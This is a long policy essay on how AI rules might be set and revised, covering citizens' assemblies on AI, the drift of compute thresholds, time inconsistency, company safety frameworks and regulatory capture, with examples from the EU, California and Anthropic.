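Ireland has held referendums on proposals from bodies chosen largely by lot. A convention of 66 residents chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair met from 2012 to 2014 and recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. A later assembly, with 99 residents and no politicians, spent five weekends on abortion. In 2017, 87% of its members voted against keeping the constitutional ban unchanged, and a year later 66.4% of voters chose to remove it.

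The Canadian province of British Columbia made a firmer commitment to a public vote, promising before its assembly on electoral reform met in 2004 to put the assembly's recommendation to a referendum. The 160 members chose a new voting system, which 57.7% of voters supported in 2005, just short of the 60% the government required.

Only a presidential promise backed the proposals of France's climate convention, which was asked to find socially fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030. As Ter-Minassian recounts, members produced 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron committed to passing them on "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. Macron then rejected three of them, including a lower motorway speed limit, and the government's 2021 climate law weakened several others. The members met again that year and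 gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

The French convention also had trouble with outside influence. Some members felt that experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with what the members wanted. Activists also lobbied members near the venue.

### Assemblies and public input on AI

Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The panel met for three weekends and produced nine key messages, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. It could not change the main decisions in the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on the law two months before the first session. The organisers asked for broad "visions" rather than specific recommendations.

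Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel in person, conclude in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it mainly served to build support for existing EU policy. They report that the organisers chose not to brief members at the start on what AI is, and instead supplied a list of books and films that included *Blade Runner 2049* and a book by Microsoft's president. The more than 40 experts did not include critical groups working on digital rights and labour. When members seemed too negative about AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

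The members' conclusion is partly a matter of interpretation, and they did not simply endorse the AI Act. A press release on the Press Club Brussels site mentions that members thought EU policy did not sufficiently address deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. But the change of experts is damaging however one reads the outcome, because choosing members by lot protects very little if organisers who dislike the direction of the discussion can replace the experts.

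The Swiss assembly had more freedom, since its members chose their own issues. Their requests included a federal AI office and an independent body to audit whether AI users follow ethical rules. Members rated the organisers as highly neutral, and on average became more favourable towards AI. Neither the federal government nor parliament had commissioned the assembly, so nobody had to respond to it.

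Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has polled Americans on actual legislation. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberated on Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll had no formal role in the legislative process. In 2026 Colorado's legislators narrowed the law, so companies that use automated decision systems no longer have to write detailed risk policies or carry out lengthy impact assessments, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

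Companies have sponsored several of these exercises. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other firms. They were wary of letting agents handle medical and financial tasks but were more open to it if users had to approve the final action, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes such consultation as a way to understand what people expect, and the companies did not commit to following the results.

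Anthropic came closer to letting the public write rules. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to gather principles for an AI model's behaviour from roughly 1,000 Americans, and trained a research model on them. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released. But a small internal team, advised by outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views, but Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks the programme never came close to matching the company's reach.

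California invited every resident to take part in its recent exercise, Engaged California, instead of choosing participants by lot. The exercise opened in May 2026, and participants most strongly supported making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). An open invitation reaches more people than a lottery, but those who respond may differ greatly from those who don't.

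None of these bodies had the power to make or change a rule. More assemblies may follow. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one in Britain.

### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "Democracy Levels" that describe how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. The paper's example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI. The table instead applies the levels to a compute threshold that a regulator controls.

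| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The regulator sets the threshold alone |
| L1 | Informs | An assembly gives advice, and the regulator uses it as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | An assembly writes the new threshold, which takes effect unless the regulator amends or vetoes it by a set procedure |
| L3 | Binds | The assembly's threshold takes effect, and the regulator can't veto it if it is feasible and within the remit |
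| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding assembly meets whenever, say, 50 models have passed the threshold |
| L5 | Governs the process | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such assemblies meet |

The AI exercises so far have reached L1 at most. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend moving up the levels as fast as possible, because a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative members could be worse than no binding decision. They also note that binding power can be temporary, lasting two years for example, and that an organisation can use different levels for different decisions.

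The step from L1 to L2 may matter most in practice, because it changes what happens if politicians do nothing. A government can ignore the advice at L1 without explaining itself, but at L2 it has to stop the change openly. An assembly at L2 would have roughly the position that the European Commission now has with delegated acts.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), opposes letting assemblies make binding decisions. Assemblies are meant to let members learn and change their minds, but members who do so stop thinking as the public does. Everyone else would then have to obey a decision they may disagree with, made by people they cannot vote out, which Lafont calls blind deference. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes, as quoted by Petit and Oleart. The Irish vote on abortion is consistent with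 her concern, since the assembly's majority for change was about 20 points larger than the public's.

Defenders of assemblies reply that people already defer to legislators and scientists. They do, but voters can remove legislators and can tell roughly what they stand for from their party. The reply is stronger when it compares assemblies with scientific panels, whose members the public can't remove either and who resemble the public much less than assembly members do.

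Another reply is that people can reasonably trust an assembly because its members are like them and have no political careers to protect. Lafont answers that a group resembling the whole public must include many people you disagree with. If you favor far looser rules for AI companies than most people do, you have no particular reason to trust the majority of a representative sample.

Landemore has argued that lotteries are democratic because everyone has an equal chance of serving. The chance is small. If California held an assembly of 150 people every year, an adult who lived there for 60 years would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of ever taking part.

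Referendums answer Lafont's objection better, because the majority who weren't selected for the assembly make the final decision, as in Ireland. They suit large, lasting choices, such as whether to allow self-improving AI at all, but not a threshold that may need to change every year, because few people would study the question and many wouldn't vote.

Lafont accepts assemblies that help the public argue with its government. An assembly could show that informed people reject a rule the legislature passed quietly, and publish its reasons for the public to judge. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a similar system since 2019. A permanent council of residents chosen by lot picks topics for assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations and explain any it rejects. Lafont's objection doesn't apply here, because the assemblies' recommendations aren't binding.

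### What an assembly could decide on Proposals A and B

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. It argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information.

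For Proposal A, an assembly could settle the value choices that a scientific panel should leave open. Its members could decide how confident the state should be that few models between the two thresholds are dangerous before it exempts them, and how much cost to companies is justified to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator could then work out which threshold meets the assembly's standard.

The members would still depend on experts for the figures. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that experts can capture an assembly unless it also hears from competing experts. For Proposal A, the witnesses should include someone who doubts the published compute estimates. Lobbyists or persuasive AI systems can also reach members at home between sessions.

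An assembly would find it harder to decide on Proposal B, which would double the share of compute that a developer may spend on AI research done by AI systems. Part of the evidence is secret because Anthropic redacted some of what METR saw. An assembly that saw secret evidence could not fully explain its decision to everyone else, which strengthens Lafont's objection. It would also have little time, since California's bill would have officials review the cap every quarter, while the French convention took several months.

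But much of the disagreement about Proposal B is over how much risk AI's benefits are worth, and the people affected live all over the world. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies.

Landemore and Tang base their reasoning on the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only out of fear that the others will leave. They think the AI race is similar, because each laboratory and country would do better if all slowed down together but fears that the others won't. The laboratories and countries need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators who are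 hired by the companies and judge them against the companies' own limits can't reassure a rival government.

A global assembly might be a more credible witness, but it could not do the verification itself, and the American and Chinese governments would have to trust it. If members were drawn in proportion to population, about 17 of every 100 would come from China, and American officials might doubt that those members could speak freely. The stag hunt comparison assumes that each side prefers a joint slowdown to winning the race, and some officials in both countries may not.

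For Proposal B, a state or national assembly could take on the more modest task of deciding in advance what developers must demonstrate before an official may double the cap, for instance that they can reliably detect when a model deceives its monitors. Officials could then act within a quarter, and the assembly's members could meet again a year later to judge whether the officials had followed those conditions.

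## How fast the rules should be open to change

An assembly can set conditions in advance, but officials can act on them within a quarter only if the procedure for changing the rule is that quick. Most procedures are slower, and AI keeps developing during the lag between recognising that a rule needs to change and the new version taking effect.

### How far a threshold drifts

Suppose a legislature wants a threshold to keep pace with a quantity that doubles every *d* months, and revising the threshold takes *L* months. By the time the revision takes effect, the old threshold is wrong by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). If *d* is 6, that factor is 8 for a lag of 18 months and about 1.4 for a lag of 3 months.

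For training compute, the measured value of *d* is a little lower. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so it doubles every 5.2 months. At that rate, it grows 11-fold during an 18-month lag and 1.5-fold during a 3-month lag.

The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, so a compute threshold meant to catch anyone spending more than a certain sum would be off by a factor of just 1.8 after 18 months. A threshold based on ability would go out of date faster. A model's "time horizon" is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a limit on time horizon would be off by a factor of about 18 after 18 months.

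The tests go out of date too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A legislature that set a limit on time horizons would have to keep replacing the test as well as the limit.

All these figures assume steady growth, but METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If growth in the quantity behind a threshold sped up that much, *d* would halve and the error would be squared, so a factor of 11 would become about 120.

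The formula gives the size of the error but not its direction. Growing compute makes a fixed threshold too low, while better algorithms make it too high. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those numbers may be too high, since outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute.

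A legislature could shrink the error without speeding up revision by writing the expected growth into the law. If it assumed fivefold annual growth and the true rate was fourfold, the threshold would be off by a factor of only 1.4 after 18 months. But the law would loosen every year, whether or not anyone had checked that the newly exempt models were safe.

### Four lags compared

The Digital Omnibus, with which EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, is the best recent measure of how long ordinary legislation takes. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, and the Council followed on June 29. It took effect on July 27, 250 days after the proposal and six days before August 2, when most duties on high-risk AI systems would have begun. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators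 separated it from a larger package and fast-tracked it to beat that deadline.

The table compares that lag with three others. The delegated act concerns researchers' access to data from large online platforms, and the American agency rule is the EPA's limit on fine particles. The emergency order is a 2021 Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested for it.

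| Route | Example | Lag | Error in a compute threshold after that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | OSHA's vaccination rule | 2 months | 1.3 times |
| Fast-tracked EU law | Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 3 times |
| EU delegated act | Platform data access | 12 months | 5 times |
| US agency rule | EPA's particle limit | 3 years | about 120 times |

These are single cases, and most of the times are counted from when officials made their plans public, usually after somebody had already recognised the need for change. For example, the standards bodies first missed a deadline about 15 months before the Omnibus took effect.

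The delegated act took longer than the law, though legislatures delegate partly to save time. The Omnibus had a fixed deadline and the support of many companies, while the Commission has faced no comparable pressure to use its power over the compute threshold. The OSHA rule was quick because American law lets the agency skip public comment when workers face grave danger. But the Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks after publication, on the ground that Congress had not authorised so broad a measure. A law that lets officials act quickly therefore also needs to state clearly what they may do.

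The Omnibus mostly delayed duties under the AI Act. Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess students, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties on AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Providers of existing systems that generate text, images or sound got four extra months to start marking their output as artificial. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning systems that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

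A delay like this can have permanent effects. According to the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to launch such systems.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act excessive and the Omnibus a missed chance to fix it, with changes "more cosmetic than real". People who want stricter rules can share part of that complaint, because legislators under time pressure found it easier to move a date than to settle what the rule should require.

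### Time inconsistency

So far the argument favours speed. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the main argument against it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government free to choose the best policy at every moment can end up with worse results than one that has to keep its word. In one of their examples, a government announces that it won't build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build there. People expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to act.

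Proposal B, which would double the share of compute that a developer may use for AI research done by AI systems, has the same structure. In an invented example, the existing cap gives the public safety benefits worth $50 million a year. A developer can spend $10 million to prepare for the cap, for example by hiring more human researchers. Obeying it then costs the developer another $20 million a year, compared with $100 million a year for a developer that hasn't prepared.

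An honest official who weighs these costs will keep the cap if the developer has prepared, because the $50 million safety benefit exceeds the $20 million cost. If the developer hasn't prepared, the same official will accept Proposal B, because keeping the cap would cost $100 million. The developer can predict this. Preparing costs it $30 million in total, while failing to prepare costs it nothing if the official loosens the cap at once. So it doesn't prepare, the official loosens the cap, and the public loses the safety benefit. If the official could not loosen the cap, the developer would prepare, and society would be $20 million better off.

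The official in this example is neither corrupt nor mistaken. The trouble comes from being able to reconsider quickly.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the idea to regulation in the 1990s. He argued that elected politicians find it hard to make credible commitments, promises that others believe they will keep, because the next election is never far off and a new majority can undo whatever the old one did. He proposed delegating to independent regulators whose leaders politicians can't easily dismiss. The US Congress has mostly been unable to do this since *Trump v. Slaughter*, so American lawmakers who want a commitment to last may have to rely on slow procedures instead.

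The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, thought this problem was overstated. He argued in the 1990s that central bankers could simply decline the tempting option, and that most did. A regulator that expects to deal with the same companies for years also has a reason to protect its reputation. But central bankers had a long record for people to judge, while an AI regulator would start with none.

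The Omnibus suggests that such promises can give way under pressure. In July 2025 large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before the main duties took effect, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*. The Commission replied that "there is no stop the clock", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reported that in September the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay while the Commission was weighing one. The Commission proposed a delay in November, 138 days after ruling it out.

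A more innocent explanation for the delay is that the standards companies needed were late. Time inconsistency could still have played a part, because standards bodies and national governments have less reason to meet a deadline they expect to move. Whatever the cause, companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than those that waited, and both groups will remember this when they decide how seriously to take the December 2027 deadline.

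### Companies that revise their own rules

Each AI company can change its own voluntary safety framework almost at will. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months of that period.

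Some of these revisions corrected mistakes. Anthropic first required thorough tests of its models every three months, found that this made teams put frequency ahead of quality, and changed the interval to six months in 2024. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports. A single body that controls the rules can also tighten them quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

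The revision of February 24, 2026 removed the policy's central promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier versions tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. The new version made a pause depend largely on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

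The timing fits Kydland and Prescott's account. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which would have triggered further duties, although it judged that its newest model had not crossed it. Two weeks later the company replaced the policy. Similarly, in May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. The company said that the threats in question did not call for such protection.

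The changes may still have been right on the merits. One company pausing alone might do little good, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model even though it judged that the threshold did not require one. But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

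OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in a similar direction. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind tightened its Frontier Safety Framework by adding harmful manipulation, roughly the danger OpenAI had dropped. But it also describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers provided them.

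All three companies now link at least some of their safeguards to what their rivals do. A regulator would not have rivals in the same sense, and it would have to give public reasons for a change. But governments worry about falling behind other countries much as companies worry about falling behind each other, so the evidence partly applies to regulators too.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

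Officials mostly need speed to tighten rules, when they discover a danger that the existing rules don't cover. Commitment matters mostly when they might loosen a rule, because developers need to believe that officials won't do so as soon as the rule becomes costly. A law can therefore let a regulator tighten a rule within weeks but require evidence, notice and a waiting period before loosening one.

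The waiting period has to be long enough to change what developers do. In the invented example, an unprepared developer loses $100 million a year under the cap, and preparing costs $30 million. If officials can double the cap after a quarter, waiting costs the developer $25 million, so it still won't prepare. If they need six months, waiting costs $50 million, and preparing is cheaper. California's bill on self-improvement, under which officials would review the cap every quarter, could therefore let them raise it too quickly. The bill could keep the quarterly review for lowering the cap and require two or more reviews before raising it.

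American law already has rules like this. In 1987 Congress barred the Department of Energy from weakening its efficiency standards for household appliances. The Clinton administration raised the standard for air conditioners in January 2001, and the Bush administration replaced it with a weaker one in 2002. A federal appeals court restored the stricter standard in 2004 because the 1987 law didn't allow the department to weaken it.

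The obvious objection to a ratchet like this is that it keeps mistakes in place. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Chemists could then detect only fairly large amounts. As their instruments improved, the ban reached traces of pesticide whose risk was tiny, and a court ruled in 1992 that regulators could not make exceptions for them. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996. A fixed compute threshold can go wrong in the same way, because what developers can build with a given amount of compute changes over time.

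An outdated rule can also make people less safe. If a year's delay left the threshold five times too low, regulators would have to watch many more models, which would stretch the AI Office's small evaluation unit. Officials may hesitate to tighten a rule if they know they can't undo it.

It isn't always clear whether a change tightens the rules. A strict limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, seems to do so, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic fears that it would push companies towards riskier kinds of training. Quick tightening also creates its own commitment problem. Kydland and Prescott also discussed patents, which a government is tempted to cancel once the inventions exist, but inventors who expect this will invent less. Similarly, a developer who fears that officials will ban a product after it has spent the money may never build it, even if the product would have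 saved lives.

These objections apply more to rules that can never be loosened than to a delay of known length. A law could let developers ask for a loosening and require the regulator to decide within, say, nine months. It could also exempt corrections of plain errors, as the US Clean Water Act does when it lets regulators relax a pollution permit because of a technical mistake or new information. Supporters of Proposal A, which would raise the compute threshold tenfold, would then have to wait and produce evidence, but no one could block them by doing nothing.

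### Expiry dates and emergency orders

A sunset clause helps a rule's opponents. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, for example, ended in September 2004, ten years after it passed, because Congress did not renew it. Ordinary safety rules are better off with a compulsory review date, after which they stay in force unless somebody changes them.

Expiry dates suit temporary tightening much better. A regulator that has just learned of a danger can act on weak evidence if its order will lapse in a few months, and the deadline forces it to gather better evidence. The law behind OSHA's vaccination rule works roughly like this, since the agency is supposed to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months. In EU farm policy, the Commission can use an urgency procedure to make a delegated act apply at once, but it must repeal the act if Parliament or the Council objects.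 The AI Act has no such procedure for the compute threshold, so an urgent tightening takes the same route as Proposal A, though the Commission can still designate individual models.

Lawmakers could also put the expiry date on a loosening of the rules. If officials doubled the cap in Proposal B for six months, the old cap would return unless they showed that the higher one had been safe, and companies would have to argue for keeping it. This protection is weaker than it looks, because by then the developer would have built its research around the higher cap and would be in the same position as the unprepared developer. Restoring the old cap also would not undo what the developer's AI systems had already discovered.

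Temporary powers also tend to last. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each extension of an emergency should need a larger majority than the one before. South Africa's constitution has a similar rule. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. Every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members. For an AI safety order, the same design would let one official act overnight but require broader agreement to keep the order in place over time. It would also let a minority block the extension of an order that was still needed, so the regulator would have to use the first months to write a permanent rule.

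## How each body can be captured

A waiting period before officials loosen a rule gives the public time to object, but it also gives companies time to try to influence the officials. If companies succeed often enough, the officials are captured. People blame capture for almost any decision they dislike, so the term needs a strict definition.

### Capture and ordinary influence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call regulation captured when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards itself. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show that:

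1. the public interest required a certain policy, described precisely enough for evidence to refute the claim
2. the actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry
3. the industry meant this to happen, and its efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Many accusations of capture establish only a motive. Carpenter and Moss compare them to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two quarrel a few days earlier. Their best American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares from 1938 and admitted no new major airline in four decades. A Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that such agencies generally favoured the companies they were supposed to regulate. Even so, Carpenter and Moss say proof that the airlines caused the board's decisions is elusive.

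A regulator could adopt Proposal A, which would raise a compute threshold tenfold, without being captured. A company might persuade it on the merits, with good evidence that the newly exempt models are harmless. A new government might openly order the change because its voters want lighter rules, which is political control. Lobbying is an attempt to win such a change, and it often fails. Capture would require the regulator to keep making decisions like this against the public interest because companies had pushed for them.

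With AI, it is especially hard to say what the public interest requires. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most did not think American AI policy was captured. The interviews took place in early 2024, before any state had passed a frontier AI law, so they are better evidence about methods of influence than about results.

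Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, a rule does less good than it could but is still better than no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common, so a sign of capture is usually a reason to reform the body rather than abolish it.

### Money, information and outlook

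The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture through money in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake will organise while the public will not. For example, he explained state limits on truck weights partly by the influence of railways, which competed with trucks.

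California's 2025 law, SB 53, binds only five companies, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Suppose a rule costs each of them $10 million a year and gives the state's 39 million residents safety worth $100 million a year in total. The benefit is twice the total cost. But each company would gain by spending up to $10 million a year to get rid of the rule, while each resident would lose only about $2.56 a year without it, which is hardly enough to justify spending an afternoon writing letters to defend it.

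Stigler mostly worried that established companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite "corrosive capture", where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Most of Wei's interviewees feared corrosive capture in AI, and only three talked about companies using rules against competitors. Some mentioned industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, which is what Proposal A would do.

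Companies also have influence because officials depend on them for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know, who in AI are mostly the dominant companies. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, such as deciding which risks get discussed, as an important channel. Nine named withholding information or releasing it selectively. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics.

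Companies do not seem to capture regulators by overwhelming them with evidence, at least in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles. The paper finds little support for the idea that comments alone capture regulators. But a count of citations can't detect private meetings or evidence that a company withholds, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

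The remaining route is a shared outlook, often called cultural capture. Officials who spend years with an industry may adopt its views without noticing. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new railway regulator, because as it aged it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss point out, this shows what Olney expected, not what the regulator did. In AI, seven of Wei's interviewees worried about the influence of status on officials, who may admire technology executives or assume that only people who build AI understand its risks.

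### How many people an outsider has to sway

The bodies that might have the power to revise the rules differ in how many people an outsider would have to sway and how long the resulting influence would last. The table uses real bodies where they exist and assumes that California passes the December 7 bill capping self-improvement.

| Body | Fewest people to sway | How long they serve | Main weakness | What the public sees |
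|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 30 of 60 members, to stop a formal warning | Two years, renewable | Future jobs and access to company data | Little, if a warning never appears |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | One director | Until the governor replaces them | Thin staffing and political removal | The decision, but not necessarily the pressure |
| California Legislature | 62 members and the governor, to loosen a law | Up to 12 years | Campaign money | The votes, but not the bargaining over the text |
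| Citizens' assembly of 150 | 76 members, or a few organisers | A few months | Choice of witnesses and agenda | The hearings, but seldom how organisers chose the witnesses |

An arrangement that requires several independent approvals makes an outsider sway more than one of these bodies.

A company needs to win over fewer people when it wants to stop a rule from tightening. In California, it needs only the governor or enough members of one committee, such as the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills go forward.

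Companies have more to gain from influencing officials who serve longer. If loosening a rule saves the five companies $50 million a year between them, a friendly official who stays for eight years could be worth $400 million to them. An assembly disbands after it reports, and nobody knows its members' names before the draw. Lobbyists therefore have little time to build relationships with members and more reason to concentrate on the organisers.

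### What lobbying changed in SB 53

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is less cautious than the 2024 interview study and describes the industry's control of public debate and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. SB 53 is a good case for testing such claims because official documents record how it changed.

Three campaign groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers then narrowed it in many places. One amendment removed the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer", and the California Assembly committee's analysis lists other amendments that attracted less attention. These dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally,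 and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also allowed false statements about risk if the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

It is still unclear who wrote the changes. A spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, campaign groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office told the newspaper it was unable to say who had made particular edits. A committee later withheld its records of direct contact with Wiener and his staff, citing a legal exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so.

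The changes to SB 53 clearly moved it towards what its industry opponents wanted, as the committee acknowledged, but it is harder to prove that lobbying caused them. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier, so Wiener had good reason to write one that Newsom would sign. People also disagree about whether the changes harmed the public, although Newsom's 2026 request for wider incident reporting suggests that narrowing the reporting requirement was a mistake. SB 53 is therefore a plausible case of weak corrosive capture, since it does less than the original bill but more than no law.

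New York's amendment to its frontier AI law copied large sections of California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to a later San Francisco Public Press report. When states copy each other's laws, a company that wins a change in one state may get it in others with much less effort.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Legislators need money to run for office, and AI companies and their investors now supply a lot of it. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts but may not give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state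 laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes about 42% of the networks' primary spending to this contest.

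Cryptocurrency and AI money did not do much better in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side it backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The largest sum spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

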